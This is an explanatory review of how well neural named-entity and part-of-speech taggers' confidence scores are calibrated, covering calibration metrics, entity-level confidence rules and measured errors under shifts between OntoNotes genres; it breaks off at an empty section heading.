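# Confidence calibration of neural sequence taggers under shifts of genre and language

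## What does it mean for a tagger's confidence to be calibrated?

A sequence tagger assigns one label to every token (roughly, a word or punctuation mark) in a text. Part-of-speech taggers mark each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Named entity recognition (NER) finds names, such as those of people, places and organisations, and gives each a type. Neural taggers also give each label a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that is the probability the model assigns to its own prediction. Confidence is calibrated when it matches the share of predictions that are correct, so 80% of the labels assigned with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. The same model, with unchanged parameters, can be calibrated on newswire but not on telephone transcripts, or in English but not in Hindi.

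### From raw scores to probabilities

NER labels usually follow the BIO scheme, in which B marks the beginning of an entity, I a token inside it and O a token outside any entity:

| Maria | Lopez | joined | Siemens | in | Munich | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-PER | I-PER | O | B-ORG | O | B-LOC | O |

The B label separates adjacent names. *Text Chunking using Transformation-Based Learning* (Ramshaw and Marcus, 1995) used B only for a phrase that directly follows another, but in the variant now common, every entity starts with B. Each entity type needs its own B and I labels, and all types share the O label, so three types require seven labels. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this seven-label set for company filings and news.

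Most current taggers build on a pretrained encoder, a network such as BERT that has already learned from large amounts of unlabelled text. The encoder turns each token into a vector that depends on the whole sentence. A final layer turns the vector into one raw score z per label, and the softmax function turns the raw scores into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σⱼ exp(z(j))

Suppose the scores for "Siemens" are 4 for B-ORG, 2 for B-PER, 1 for B-LOC and 0 for O, with the three I labels so far below zero that their exponentials are negligible. The other exponentials are 54.6, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02. The tagger therefore assigns B-ORG with confidence 0.83. Temperature scaling, a common way to correct miscalibration, divides the raw scores by one fitted number before taking the exponentials. A name of several tokens has one such probability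 for each token, and these can be combined in more than one way into a confidence for the whole entity.

Softmax converts a tagger's scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, but it does not ensure that labels given a probability of 0.83 are correct 83% of the time.

### The definition

The standard definition comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Write Ŷ for the predicted label, Y for the true one and P̂ for the confidence. A model is perfectly calibrated if

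P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

A model is overconfident where its accuracy is lower than its confidence, and underconfident where its accuracy is higher. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions because, as Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, a single prediction is either right or wrong. A single confidence of 0.7 is therefore always off, by 0.3 if the label is right and by 0.7 if it is wrong.

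The definition considers only the most probable label, not how the remaining probability is divided among the others. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes between a person, an animal and an empty scene. Two models can give "empty" the same confidence but assign different probabilities to "person" and "animal", a difference that matters for a self-driving car. Similarly, if a tagger labels "Siemens" B-ORG with confidence 0.83, the remaining 0.17 may be on B-PER, in which case the word is a name either way, or on O, in which case it may not be a name. Stricter definitions cover the full set of probabilities, but most of the literature uses only the top label.

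Guo and colleagues also made overconfidence a lasting concern. On a collection of small photographs, they found that an old five-layer network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but its confidence far exceeded its accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) showed that some later families of image models are both accurate and well calibrated, so researchers need to measure overconfidence in each model rather than assume it.

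### Measuring the gap

Confidence is continuous, so hardly any two predictions share exactly the same value. Researchers therefore usually sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's mean confidence with its share of correct predictions. A reliability diagram plots the share of correct predictions against mean confidence. Perfect calibration lies on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, a limitation that Guo and colleagues note.

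Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, weighting each bin by its size. For bins m = 1 to M, with n(m) of the n predictions in bin m:

ECE = Σₘ (n(m) / n) · |accuracy(m) − confidence(m)|

Maximum calibration error (MCE) takes the worst bin instead:

MCE = maxₘ |accuracy(m) − confidence(m)|

Here is an invented case with 200 predictions in three bins of equal width.

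| Confidence range | Predictions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 20 | 0.30 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 40 | 0.55 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 140 | 0.95 | 119 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The last column sums to 0.10, so the ECE is 10 percentage points. The MCE is 20 points and comes from the smallest bin. If two of the ten correct predictions in that bin had been wrong, its gap would have shrunk to 10 points, so MCE is not very reliable on small test sets.

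ECE has problems that affect any comparison between genres or languages. One is that it depends on the binning. If all 200 predictions go into a single bin, the over- and underconfidence partly cancel, and ECE drops from 10 points to 4, the difference between the mean confidence of 0.805 and the accuracy of 0.765. In a toy example from Pavlovic, nine predictions have an ECE of 10.4 points with five bins and 17.6 with ten, or 23.6 if the one confidence of exactly 0.70 goes into the bin above the edge instead of the one below. On full test sets, however, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2022), in *Calibrating Zero-shot Cross-lingual (Un-)structured Predictions*, saw little change when they went from 100 bins down to 10.

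Crowding of predictions into a few bins is harder to avoid. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) reports that with 10 to 20 bins, one or two typically contribute most of the ECE, because networks tend to be very confident. In a tagger, those bins contain mostly O labels. The filings that Zheng and colleagues tested on contain only 295 entities in 299 sentences, and all other tokens are labeled O. An ECE computed over single tokens therefore mostly measures calibration on ordinary words rather than on entities.

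Small samples inflate ECE. If a bin holds 20 predictions, each with confidence 0.8 and an 80% chance of being right, its observed accuracy will differ from 80% by about 7 points on average. With 2,000 predictions, the average gap is about 0.7 points. ECE uses the absolute values of these gaps, so they don't cancel across bins. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times and found that ECE computed with 15 equal-width bins was systematically large even though the true error was zero; their illustration uses samples of 200 predictions. Using bins that each hold the same number of predictions reduced the bias. A tagger can therefore look worse calibrated on a target test set only because that set is much smaller than the source test set. Zheng and colleagues, who had about 300 sentences per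 test set, interpreted differences in ECE only qualitatively.

ECE also does not show the direction of miscalibration. In the table, the tagger is underconfident in the two lower bins and overconfident in the top one, which the ECE of 10 points does not reveal. Lane lists a signed version that drops the absolute value. Here it is 0.02 + 0.01 − 0.07 = −0.04, and the negative sign means the tagger is overconfident on balance. Because its size is below the ECE, some bins must be underconfident.

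One defect of ECE is that a useless model can get a perfect score of 0. If 90% of a text's tokens lie outside any name, a tagger that labels every token O with confidence 0.9 finds no names, yet its ECE is 0. Any other model whose confidence always equals its average accuracy also has an ECE of 0.

For that reason many authors report the Brier score as well, which needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between the probabilities and the truth, over N predictions and K labels, with y = 1 for the true label and 0 for the others:

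Brier = (1 / NK) · Σᵢ Σₖ (p(i,k) − y(i,k))²

With the seven labels above, the prediction for "Siemens" adds 0.006 to the average if the true label is B-ORG and 0.21 if it is B-PER. Some papers, including *An Overview of Uncertainty Calibration for Text Classification* (Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal, 2021), omit the division by K, so Brier scores from different papers may be on different scales.

A calibrated model gets a worse Brier score if its probabilities are uninformative. Lane compares two models on a yes-or-no task where half the cases are "yes". One always answers 50%; the other answers 80% or 20%, and those figures are accurate. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second 0.16, where lower is better. The score also depends on calibration, so a worse score on a new genre may mean that the probabilities are off, or only that the tagger can no longer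 tell the cases apart.

### Calibration and ranking

A separate measure, error-detection AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), shows how well confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, use two imaginary stock-market models to show the difference between calibration and this kind of separation. The last two columns of the table follow from the formulas.

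| Model | Share correct | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 points | 0.5 |
| B | 40% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 40 points | 1.0 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the 5% of predictions that are wrong. Model B's probabilities are badly wrong, yet a cut at 0.5 keeps every correct prediction and discards every mistake. Improving calibration need not affect how well confidence separates correct predictions from errors, or vice versa. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) simulated 10,000 predictions from a calibrated model and then shifted all the confidences. The ECE changed but the AUROC did not, because AUROC depends only on how the predictions are ordered by confidence.

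Some NER studies report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) instead. Precision is the share of predicted entities that are right, recall is the share of true entities that the tagger finds, and the curve plots one against the other as the confidence threshold changes. If correct predictions are the class to detect, random ranking gives an AUPRC equal to the share of predictions that are correct, which is about 0.9 for a tagger that is right 90% of the time and 0.5 for one that is right half the time. AUPRC therefore tends to fall when accuracy falls on a new genre, even if the ranking is as good as before.

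Which property matters depends on the use. A review queue sends doubtful predictions to a human, and if reviewers simply start from the lowest confidence, ranking is enough. Ranking can help a lot. On filings like its training text, the BERT tagger of Zheng and colleagues had a precision of 66.7% over all predicted entities and 98.7% over the more confident half. A rule that accepts every prediction above 0.95 without review also needs predictions at 0.95 to be right about 95% of the time. Systems that remove personal data use such thresholds, and *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) notes that a missed name often does more harm there than a needless deletion. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) set each system's balance of precision and recall on development data and kept it for the test set, which is safe only if confidence means the same thing on both. In some filters the threshold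 barely matters. When *Hardening x402* (2026) raised it from 0.3 to 0.7 in a filter for payment data, F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, fell from 0.899 to 0.898. Fixed patterns caught most of the items in that filter, and only person names depended on a tagger. In active learning, a third use, annotators next label the sentences on which the model is least confident, so misleading confidence wastes their time.

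### Source and target

The probability in the definition of calibration is taken over a population of texts, so a claim that a tagger is calibrated is incomplete without a statement of which texts it covers. The source is the genre or language the tagger was trained on, and the target is the one it is applied to. A test is in-domain if it uses new text from the source genre or language and out-of-domain if it uses text from a different one.

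Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024) studied both kinds of change in *Are Data Augmentation Methods in Named Entity Recognition Applicable for Uncertainty Estimation?* For genre, they trained on one part of the OntoNotes 5.0 corpus and tested on another. The corpus has six parts: broadcast conversation, broadcast news, magazines, newswire, telephone conversation and web text. For language, they trained on English and tested on languages such as German and Hindi. This is zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, in which the tagger sees no labelled examples in the target language. It works because a multilingual encoder has already been trained on raw text in many languages, so the model may have seen the target language before, though not the task in that language.

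A real change of domain usually alters several things at once. Zheng and colleagues moved from company filings to financial news and then to tweets, and warn that these collections also differ in annotation process, topic, period and density of names. OntoNotes comes closer to isolating genre because all six parts share the same 18 entity types. The parts still differ in size, with 780 sentences in the magazine test set and 2,211 in the broadcast conversation test set, and this difference alone is enough to shift an ECE slightly.

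## How is a confidence computed for a whole entity, and how much does the choice change the result?

Two research groups can test the same tagger on the same text and get very different ECEs if they define a prediction differently. A prediction can be a single label, an entity or the labelling of a whole sentence. For entities, they also need a rule that turns several token probabilities into one confidence.

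### Events of interest

Kuleshov and Liang (2015), in *Calibrated Structured Prediction*, set out the framework that later work on taggers uses. They address the problem of having too many possible outputs. With seven labels, there are 7⁷ = 823,543 ways to label the seven tokens of "Maria Lopez joined Siemens in Munich." and about 80 quadrillion ways to label a sentence of 20 tokens. Nobody can check the probability of each sequence against data, and users don't care about most sequences. Researchers therefore pick a few events of interest for each sentence.

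An event is a set of label sequences that have something in common. The event "Siemens is B-ORG" contains 117,649 of the 823,543 sequences. "Maria Lopez is the name of a person" contains 14,406, those that start with B-PER and I-PER and continue with anything except another I-PER. The event "this exact labelling is right" contains only one. Write x for the sentence, y for its correct label sequence and F(x, E) for the confidence that y belongs to event E. The model is perfectly calibrated if

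P(y ∈ E | F(x, E) = p) = p,

where E is a random pick from the events chosen for x.

This definition averages over all the chosen events, and Kuleshov and Liang warn that the average can hide errors. Suppose a model has to label two positions with 0 or 1. Half of the true labels are 1 at the first position, and all of them are 1 at the second. A model that predicts 1 with a confidence of 0.75 at both positions is perfectly calibrated, because 75% of its predictions are right overall. But at the first position, only 50% are right.

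### Which events to count

The simplest choice is to treat each token separately and estimate the probability that its label is right. *Ensemble Distillation for Structured Prediction* (2020) uses these token probabilities both from a tagger that chooses each label separately and from one with a conditional random field (CRF), an output layer that scores whole label sequences. Every token counts, so a missed name appears as one or more wrong O labels. However, token probabilities do not show whether the labels together identify the right entity. If a tagger labels "Maria" B-PER and "Lopez" O, one label is right and one is wrong, but the extracted name is wrong.

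A confidence can also be computed for a whole sentence, which counts as correct only if every label is right. Jagannatha and Yu (2020), in *Calibrating Structured Output Predictors for Natural Language Processing*, tried this for part-of-speech tagging of newspaper text. More than 97% of individual labels were right, but only about 60% of sentences were entirely right. Their BERT tagger had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 35.1 points over whole sentences.

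For NER, they counted each entity in the tagger's most probable label sequence as one event. Before any correction, the ECE was 3.7 points on Reuters newswire (the CoNLL 2003 dataset) and 5.6 on electronic health records. Hashimoto and colleagues also counted the entities in the best sequence. Counting this way matches what users get from a tagger, a list of names with a confidence for each.

This calculation leaves out names that the tagger misses. Suppose a source text and a target text contain 100 names each. On the source, the tagger predicts 90 names, each with a confidence of 0.9, and 81 are right. On the target, it predicts only 40, again at 0.9, and 36 are right. The ECE is 0 on both texts, although the tagger misses 19 names on the source and 64 on the target. This kind of ECE is therefore of little use for judging a tagger on a new genre or language unless recall is reported with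 it.

Jagannatha and Yu also took entities from the two or three most probable sequences to get more examples for training a forecaster, a second model that turns the tagger's scores into better confidences. Using more sequences adds correct entities, but also many more wrong ones. With the simplest forecaster, a logistic regression on the tagger's score, adding the entities from the second and third sequences raised the ECE on newswire from 2.0 to 16.6 points but lowered it on the health records from 4.0 to 2.1. A forecaster that also received the rank of the sequence and a few other features brought the newswire ECE back to about 2 points. An entity that appears in none of the sequences is still not counted.

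Jiang and colleagues object that the model's own predictions determine which events are counted here, which makes models hard to compare. A very precise and confident model would look better calibrated than one with more varied candidates. They also argue that after a difficult transfer, the most probable sequences contain too few correct entities.

Their alternative is to treat every stretch of text up to a length limit as a candidate and ask whether it is an entity of a given type. Names the tagger missed then count too, with whatever low probability it gave them. However, this produces many candidates. Jiang and colleagues allowed five tokens per span and 32 per sentence, which gives up to 150 spans, or 450 candidates with three entity types. Hashimoto and colleagues considered this approach infeasible for their own datasets, which have longer sentences and more complex label sets.

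Since hardly any candidates are entities, a useless model can again get a good score. If 2 of 450 candidates are real, a model that gives all of them a probability of 0 is off by only 0.4 percentage points. To prevent this, Jiang and colleagues kept only about 1% of the candidates that are not entities. This seems to make even a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated at any probability between 0 and 1, although they write that it should not affect such a model. If a calibrated model gives 1,000 candidates a probability of 0.5, 500 of them are real entities. The sampling keeps those 500 and about five of the others, so 99% of the remaining candidates are real and the model looks severely underconfident. The resulting ECEs do not estimate how far off the confidence of an extracted name is, and can at best be used to rank models tested in the same way.

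The ECE can vary a lot depending on which decision the confidence refers to, even for the same tagger and text. Jiang and colleagues also trained taggers on ACE, a corpus for extracting events and their participants, and measured the ECE separately for two steps. A tagger built on the multilingual encoder XLM-R and tested on English had an ECE of 36.8 points for finding the right span and 11.3 for giving the span a type.

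### From token probabilities to a span score

Suppose a tagger predicts a three-token entity, and the predicted labels have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90. The table also shows a case where the last token's label is uncertain.

| Rule | 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 | 0.98, 0.95, 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | 0.94 | 0.65 |
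| Arithmetic mean | 0.94 | 0.74 |

Hashimoto and colleagues use the product. Jagannatha and Yu gave their forecasters the geometric mean so that long entities would not get low scores merely for being long, but did not use it to calculate the uncorrected ECEs above.

The choice of rule can determine whether a tagger looks overconfident or underconfident. If 90 of 100 entities like the one in the middle column are correct, the product is 6 points too low, the minimum matches the accuracy, and the mean is 4 points too high.

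If the token probabilities are accurate, the chance that at least one of the three labels is wrong is between 0.10, the risk for the last token alone, and 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.17. The probability that the whole entity is right is therefore between 0.83 and 0.90. The product is correct if the errors are independent, and the minimum is correct if they overlap as much as possible. The mean of 0.94 is above this range, so averaging makes a tagger overconfident about entities even when its token probabilities are accurate. The product, however, gives lower confidences in a genre with longer names, even if the tagger is just as sure of every token. For example, five tokens at 0.95 have a product of 0.77.

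None of these rules accounts for whether the name's boundaries are correct. Jagannatha and Yu give an example from a cricket report in which the correct name is "Such", a bowler. The best label sequence contains "off-spinner Such", with a score of 0.90, and the second-best contains "Such", with 0.89. At most one of them can be right, so accurate probabilities would add up to no more than 1, but these scores add up to 1.79.

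Jiang and colleagues include the boundary. For a span from token i to token j with type c, and a tagger that chooses each label separately, the probability is

P(i, j, c) = p(yᵢ = B-c) · p(yᵢ₊₁ = I-c) · … · p(yⱼ = I-c) · (1 − p(yⱼ₊₁ = I-c)).

The last factor is the probability that the next token does not continue the entity. If that token has a 0.05 probability of being tagged I-c, the 0.84 from the table drops to 0.80.

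With a CRF, multiplying token probabilities no longer gives the exact probability of an entity, because the labels depend on each other. Suppose a CRF assigns "Maria Lopez" the labels B-PER I-PER with probability 0.6, O O with 0.3 and B-PER O with 0.1. The token probabilities are then 0.7 for B-PER on "Maria" and 0.6 for I-PER on "Lopez". Their product is 0.42, while the probability of the full name is 0.6.

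Culotta and McCallum (2004), in *Confidence Estimation for Information Extraction*, showed how to calculate this probability without listing all sequences. Their method, constrained forward-backward, has three steps:

1. Go through the sentence token by token and keep, for each label, the summed score of all partial sequences that end in it. At the last token, the sums add up to Z, the total for all sequences.
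2. Repeat this, but set the sum to zero wherever a label contradicts the entity. The first token must be B-c, the following ones I-c, and the token after the entity anything except I-c. The result is Z′.
3. Divide Z′ by Z.

The work grows linearly with sentence length, even though the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. Culotta and McCallum tested the method on contact details from web pages and emails, using a CRF that predates neural taggers. The correlation between a field's confidence and its correctness was 0.573, compared with 0.418 for the product of token probabilities. On a named-entity task the difference was much smaller, at 0.508 against 0.480. These correlations measure how well confidence separates correct predictions from incorrect ones, so they don't show that the exact probability is better calibrated.

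### How the outside label hides errors

In a hypothetical text of 1,000 tokens, 900 lie outside any name and have perfectly calibrated labels. The tagger gives the labels of the other 100 a confidence of 0.90, but only 60% of them are right, so their calibration error is 30 points. Because these tokens make up a tenth of the text, the token-level ECE is 3 points. In a genre where only 2% of tokens belong to names, the same 30-point error would give an ECE of 0.6 points.

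Overconfidence can add no more to token-level ECE than the tagger's overall error rate, because confidence in each bin can exceed accuracy by no more than that bin's error rate. If 98% of the labels are right, overconfidence adds at most 2 points.

Errors can also cancel out within a bin. If the 100 entity tokens share their bin with 300 outside tokens that also have a confidence of 0.90 but are all labelled correctly, then 360 of the 400 labels (90%) are correct, and the bin's gap is zero.

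Dawkins and Nejadgholi (2022), in *Region-dependent temperature scaling for certainty calibration and application to class-imbalanced token classification*, proposed giving each range of confidence the same weight. Their region-balanced calibration error is the plain average of the gaps over the set Θ of bins that hold enough predictions:

RBECE = (1 / |Θ|) · Σₘ |accuracy(m) − confidence(m)|, for the bins m in Θ.

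They used 20 bins and a threshold of 40 predictions. If the 900 outside tokens above all fall into the top bin, the region-balanced error is the average of 0 and 30, or 15 points. The table shows both measures, before any correction, for their taggers, which use the small encoder DistilBERT.

| Text | ECE (points) | Region-balanced error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 2.00 | 9.33 |
| Social media | 4.28 | 9.88 |
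| Few-NERD, with 66 entity types | 2.29 | 5.33 |
| Gene names in scientific text | 1.56 | 7.09 |
| Trained on telephone calls, tested on all of OntoNotes | 3.27 | 9.68 |
| Trained on broadcast news, tested on telephone calls | 0.95 | 5.73 |

The tagger trained on broadcast news and tested on telephone calls has the lowest ECE of all, although the two kinds of text differ sharply. Dawkins and Nejadgholi describe the telephone calls as very heavily skewed towards the outside label, which probably partly explains the low ECE. The region-balanced error is six times as large, but still lower than the error on OntoNotes as a whole.

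The new measure is better at exposing errors in the middle range of confidence, where a human reviewer most needs reliable numbers. But it groups tokens by confidence, not label, so outside tokens can still cancel out errors on entities in the same bin. It is also noisier than ECE because a bin with 41 predictions counts as much as one with many thousands. Calculating the error separately for entity labels would answer the question more directly.

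### Labels that occur rarely

Apart from the outside label, common labels can hide errors on rare ones. Kranzlein, Liu and Schneider (2021), in *Making Heads and Tails of Models with Marginal Calibration for Sparse Tagsets*, studied two English taggers with hundreds of labels. One assigns detailed syntactic categories, the other a combination of word meaning and multi-word expressions. They looked at marginal calibration, one of the stricter definitions that go beyond the top label. If a tagger gives many tokens a probability of 0.11 for B-PER, 11% of those tokens should be B-PER. With K labels, the marginal calibration error is

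√( (1 / K) · Σₖ E[(p(k) − P(Y = k | p(k)))²] ).

Some authors abbreviate it as MCE, like the unrelated maximum calibration error.

Measuring calibration for each label takes a lot of text. With five bins of 200 predictions each, a label needs 1,000 predictions, which means 100,000 tokens if it makes up 1% of them. In addition, more than 98% of the probabilities were below 0.0001 and would have outweighed the rest. Kranzlein and colleagues therefore dropped probabilities below 0.01 and sorted the labels by frequency into five groups that each cover roughly a fifth of the training tokens. For the syntactic tagger, the group for the most frequent labels contains only the noun label, and the group for the rarest contains 382 labels.

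| Tagger | Accuracy | Error, all labels | Most frequent group | Rarest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic categories, 426 labels | 96.1% | 1.67 | 1.83 | 3.96 |
| Word meanings, 598 labels | 81.1% | 3.30 | 3.56 | 5.53 |

The errors are in points. For the syntactic tagger, the rarest labels have more than twice the overall error. A correction fitted to all labels together can make this imbalance worse. Three such methods reduced the syntactic tagger's overall error by 61% to 86%, but all three increased the error for the noun label, to between 2.25 and 2.86 points. Neither tagger was tested on a new genre or language, but a target text with a different mix of labels would change the overall error even if the error in each group stayed the same.

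### Which figures can be compared

| Source | What counts as one prediction | Confidence | Error measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawkins and Nejadgholi | The top label of each token | Label probability | ECE and region-balanced error |
| Kranzlein and colleagues | Every label with a probability of at least 0.01 | Label probability | Root mean square |
| Jagannatha and Yu, NER | Each entity in the best sequence | Product | ECE |
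| Hashimoto and colleagues | Each entity in the best sequence | Product | ECE |
| Jiang and colleagues, NER | Every span of up to five tokens, with most non-entities removed | Exact span probability | ECE |

The root mean square gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. In the 1,000-token example, it would be 9.5 points, while the ECE is 3. The figures from Kranzlein and colleagues therefore cannot be compared with any ECE.

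Token-level ECEs are comparable with each other if the texts have a similar share of outside tokens, but they can't replace entity-level ones. On OntoNotes, Dawkins and Nejadgholi measured a token-level ECE of 2.0 points. Hashimoto and colleagues, who used a different encoder and less training text, measured entity-level ECEs between 11.5 and 31.2 points when they trained and tested on the same part of the corpus. Despite those differences in setup, one would expect a gap of that size if the outside label dominates the token-level figure.

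The NER results of Jagannatha and Yu and of Hashimoto and colleagues are the most comparable, since both concern entities in the best sequence. But the figures, 3.7 points on Reuters newswire and 11.7 on the newswire part of OntoNotes, come from different encoders and label sets (four entity types for Reuters, 18 for OntoNotes).

The two main experiments on shift, by Jiang and colleagues in 2022 and by Hashimoto and colleagues in 2024, measure different things for NER, so their ECEs aren't directly comparable. Each experiment still shows whether calibration error rises or falls between source and target, but the comparison by Hashimoto and colleagues leaves out the names that the tagger missed.

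## Does calibration survive a change of genre?

Calibration error usually rises when a tagger is applied to a new genre, but sometimes it falls. The error depends as much on which genres are involved as on the change of genre. The main evidence is the 2024 experiment by Hashimoto and colleagues on the six genres of OntoNotes 5.0.

### Six genres, one encoder

In OntoNotes, a genre is a type of source. The newswire in *OntoNotes Release 5.0* (Weischedel, Pradhan and colleagues, 2012) comes partly from the Wall Street Journal and partly from the English side of a Chinese-English collection, which also supplied the magazine articles. A change of genre in this corpus can therefore also be a change of publisher, or from original to translated English.

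The spoken genres are cleaner than real speech. In *Towards Robust Linguistic Analysis Using OntoNotes*, Pradhan, Moschitti and colleagues (2013) prepared the standard division into training and test data. They used manual transcripts and removed false starts, and they warn that this inflates results on speech.

Hashimoto and colleagues fine-tuned mDeBERTaV3, a multilingual encoder with 278 million parameters, on the training sentences of one genre at a time. The training sets range from 6,911 sentences for magazines to 33,908 for newswire. They repeated every run with ten random seeds and computed an entity's confidence by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. *データ拡張による固有表現抽出の不確実性推定* (橋本, 上垣外 and 渡辺, 2024), the same team's earlier Japanese version of the study, gives the number of confidence bins as ten.

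The table shows ECE in points, averaged over the seeds, before any of the corrections the paper also tests. Rows are source genres, columns are target genres, and bold marks taggers tested on their own genre.

| Trained on | Broadcast conversation | Broadcast news | Magazines | Newswire | Telephone | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast conversation | **18.9** | 17.5 | 18.8 | 23.5 | 26.2 | 57.5 |
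| Broadcast news | 19.3 | **11.5** | 20.6 | 20.1 | 25.4 | 59.0 |
| Magazines | – | – | **15.8** | – | – | – |
| Newswire | 20.7 | 15.2 | 22.7 | **11.7** | 27.8 | 60.3 |
| Telephone | 36.7 | 35.5 | 37.2 | 39.1 | **31.2** | 46.4 |
| Web | – | – | – | – | – | **28.9** |

The paper gives results for the magazine and web taggers only on their own genre. Standard deviations over the seeds range from 0.3 to 2.5 points.

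None of these taggers is well calibrated even on the genre it was trained on, where the broadcast news tagger does best and the telephone tagger worst. The newswire tagger's calibration error rises from 11.7 points on newswire to 15.2 on broadcast news and 60.3 on web text. For the broadcast conversation, broadcast news and newswire taggers, the average error is 14.0 points on their training genres and 21.5 on the other genres excluding web text. Including web text raises the second figure to 29.0, so web text accounts for about half of the increase in error.

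Moving a tagger to another genre doesn't always increase its error. The broadcast conversation tagger has a slightly lower error on broadcast news than on its own genre, and about the same error on magazines.

### Accuracy falls but confidence does not

The calibration errors closely follow the taggers' mistakes. Here are the newswire tagger's results next to its F1 score.

| Tested on | F1 (%) | 100 − F1 | ECE (points) |
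|---|---|---|---|
| Newswire | 90.1 | 9.9 | 11.7 |
| Broadcast news | 83.1 | 16.9 | 15.2 |
| Broadcast conversation | 74.3 | 25.7 | 20.7 |
| Magazines | 73.6 | 26.4 | 22.7 |
| Telephone | 72.6 | 27.4 | 27.8 |
| Web | 46.5 | 53.5 | 60.3 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.94 across all 24 combinations of source and target for which the paper gives both figures. One would expect this from a tagger that is almost certain of everything it predicts, because if confidence is always close to 1, the gap between confidence and accuracy is the share of predictions that are wrong.

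The published figures put limits on the newswire tagger's average confidence, assuming that it is overconfident in every bin. On web text, an F1 of 46.5% requires a precision of at least 30%, even with perfect recall. Average confidence is 60.3 points higher than precision, so it is at least 90%. Since it cannot exceed 100%, precision is at most 40%. On newswire, the same calculation gives a precision between 82% and 88% and an average confidence of at least 93%. From newswire to web text, precision therefore falls by more than 40 points and average confidence by less than 10.

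On web text, the gap in the worst bin is 64.3 points, only slightly more than the average gap of 60.3. Gaps this large are possible only where confidence is high, so most of the tagger's predictions on web text must have high confidence.

A user who watches only the average confidence would therefore get little warning that the newswire tagger had started to fail. ECE measured on newswire is also a poor predictor of the error elsewhere, because it mostly reflects how often the tagger is wrong on newswire.

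The telephone tagger fits the pattern less well. On newswire its F1 is 46.1%, so 100 − F1 is 53.9, but its ECE is 39.1 points. Missed names explain at least part of the difference, because they lower F1 but don't affect an ECE computed only over predicted entities.

### Separating the shift from the genres

A high error on a new genre can have three causes: the tagger may be poor to begin with, the new text may be hard for any tagger, or the two genres may differ. Comparing taggers on the same test text removes the second cause. The next table shows how many points each tagger's ECE is above or below that of the tagger trained on the target genre.

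| Tested on | From broadcast conversation | From broadcast news | From newswire | From telephone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast conversation | – | +0.4 | +1.8 | +17.8 |
| Broadcast news | +6.0 | – | +3.7 | +24.0 |
| Magazines | +3.1 | +4.8 | +6.9 | +21.4 |
| Newswire | +11.8 | +8.3 | – | +27.3 |
| Telephone | −5.0 | −5.8 | −3.4 | – |
| Web | +28.6 | +30.2 | +31.4 | +17.5 |

Excluding telephone and web text, the first three taggers do 0.4 to 11.8 points worse when trained on the wrong genre. These figures come closest to isolating the effect of the genre shift, although the taggers also differ in the size and content of their training data.

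Moving a tagger among broadcast news, magazines and newswire raises the error by 3.7 to 8.3 points, even though *What do we Really Know about State of the Art NER?* (2022) merged the three into one genre because their language varied so little. A company that trains a tagger on newswire and runs it on magazine articles might not think of this as a change of genre.

The usual result is reversed on telephone conversations, where all three taggers trained on other genres are better calibrated than the telephone tagger, with ECEs of 25.4 to 27.8 points against 31.2. Better accuracy explains only part of this. The broadcast news and newswire taggers have a higher F1 on telephone text than the telephone tagger (72.4% and 72.6% against 69.5%), but the broadcast conversation tagger has a lower ECE despite a slightly lower F1 of 68.8%.

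The likely reason is that the telephone tagger's training data contained few names. Hashimoto and colleagues say that the genre is not short of data, and its 11,162 training sentences are more than broadcast news has. But *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition* (2017) counts only 1,430 names of people, places and organisations in the OntoNotes telephone conversations, compared with 8,150 in the magazines and 52,055 in the newswire. The telephone conversations have about one such name for every ten sentences, while the magazines have about one per sentence. The telephone tagger also has calibration errors of at least 35 points on every other target, so it is a weak source in general.

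The number of training sentences does not determine how well a tagger is calibrated either. The broadcast news tagger was trained on less than a third as many sentences as the newswire tagger, yet their calibration errors on their own genres are almost the same.

The advantage of the outside taggers on telephone text is less certain than the small standard deviations suggest. The paper lists the percentage of names in each test set that newly generated training examples happened to match. For telephone text, these percentages are all multiples of 1/219, so the test set probably contains about 219 distinct names. With that many predictions, 70% of them correct, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points. The standard deviations across the ten seeds don't include this uncertainty because every run uses the same test sentences. All three outside taggers do better, but they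 were tested on the same few names, so their results are not independent.

### Can the web figures be trusted?

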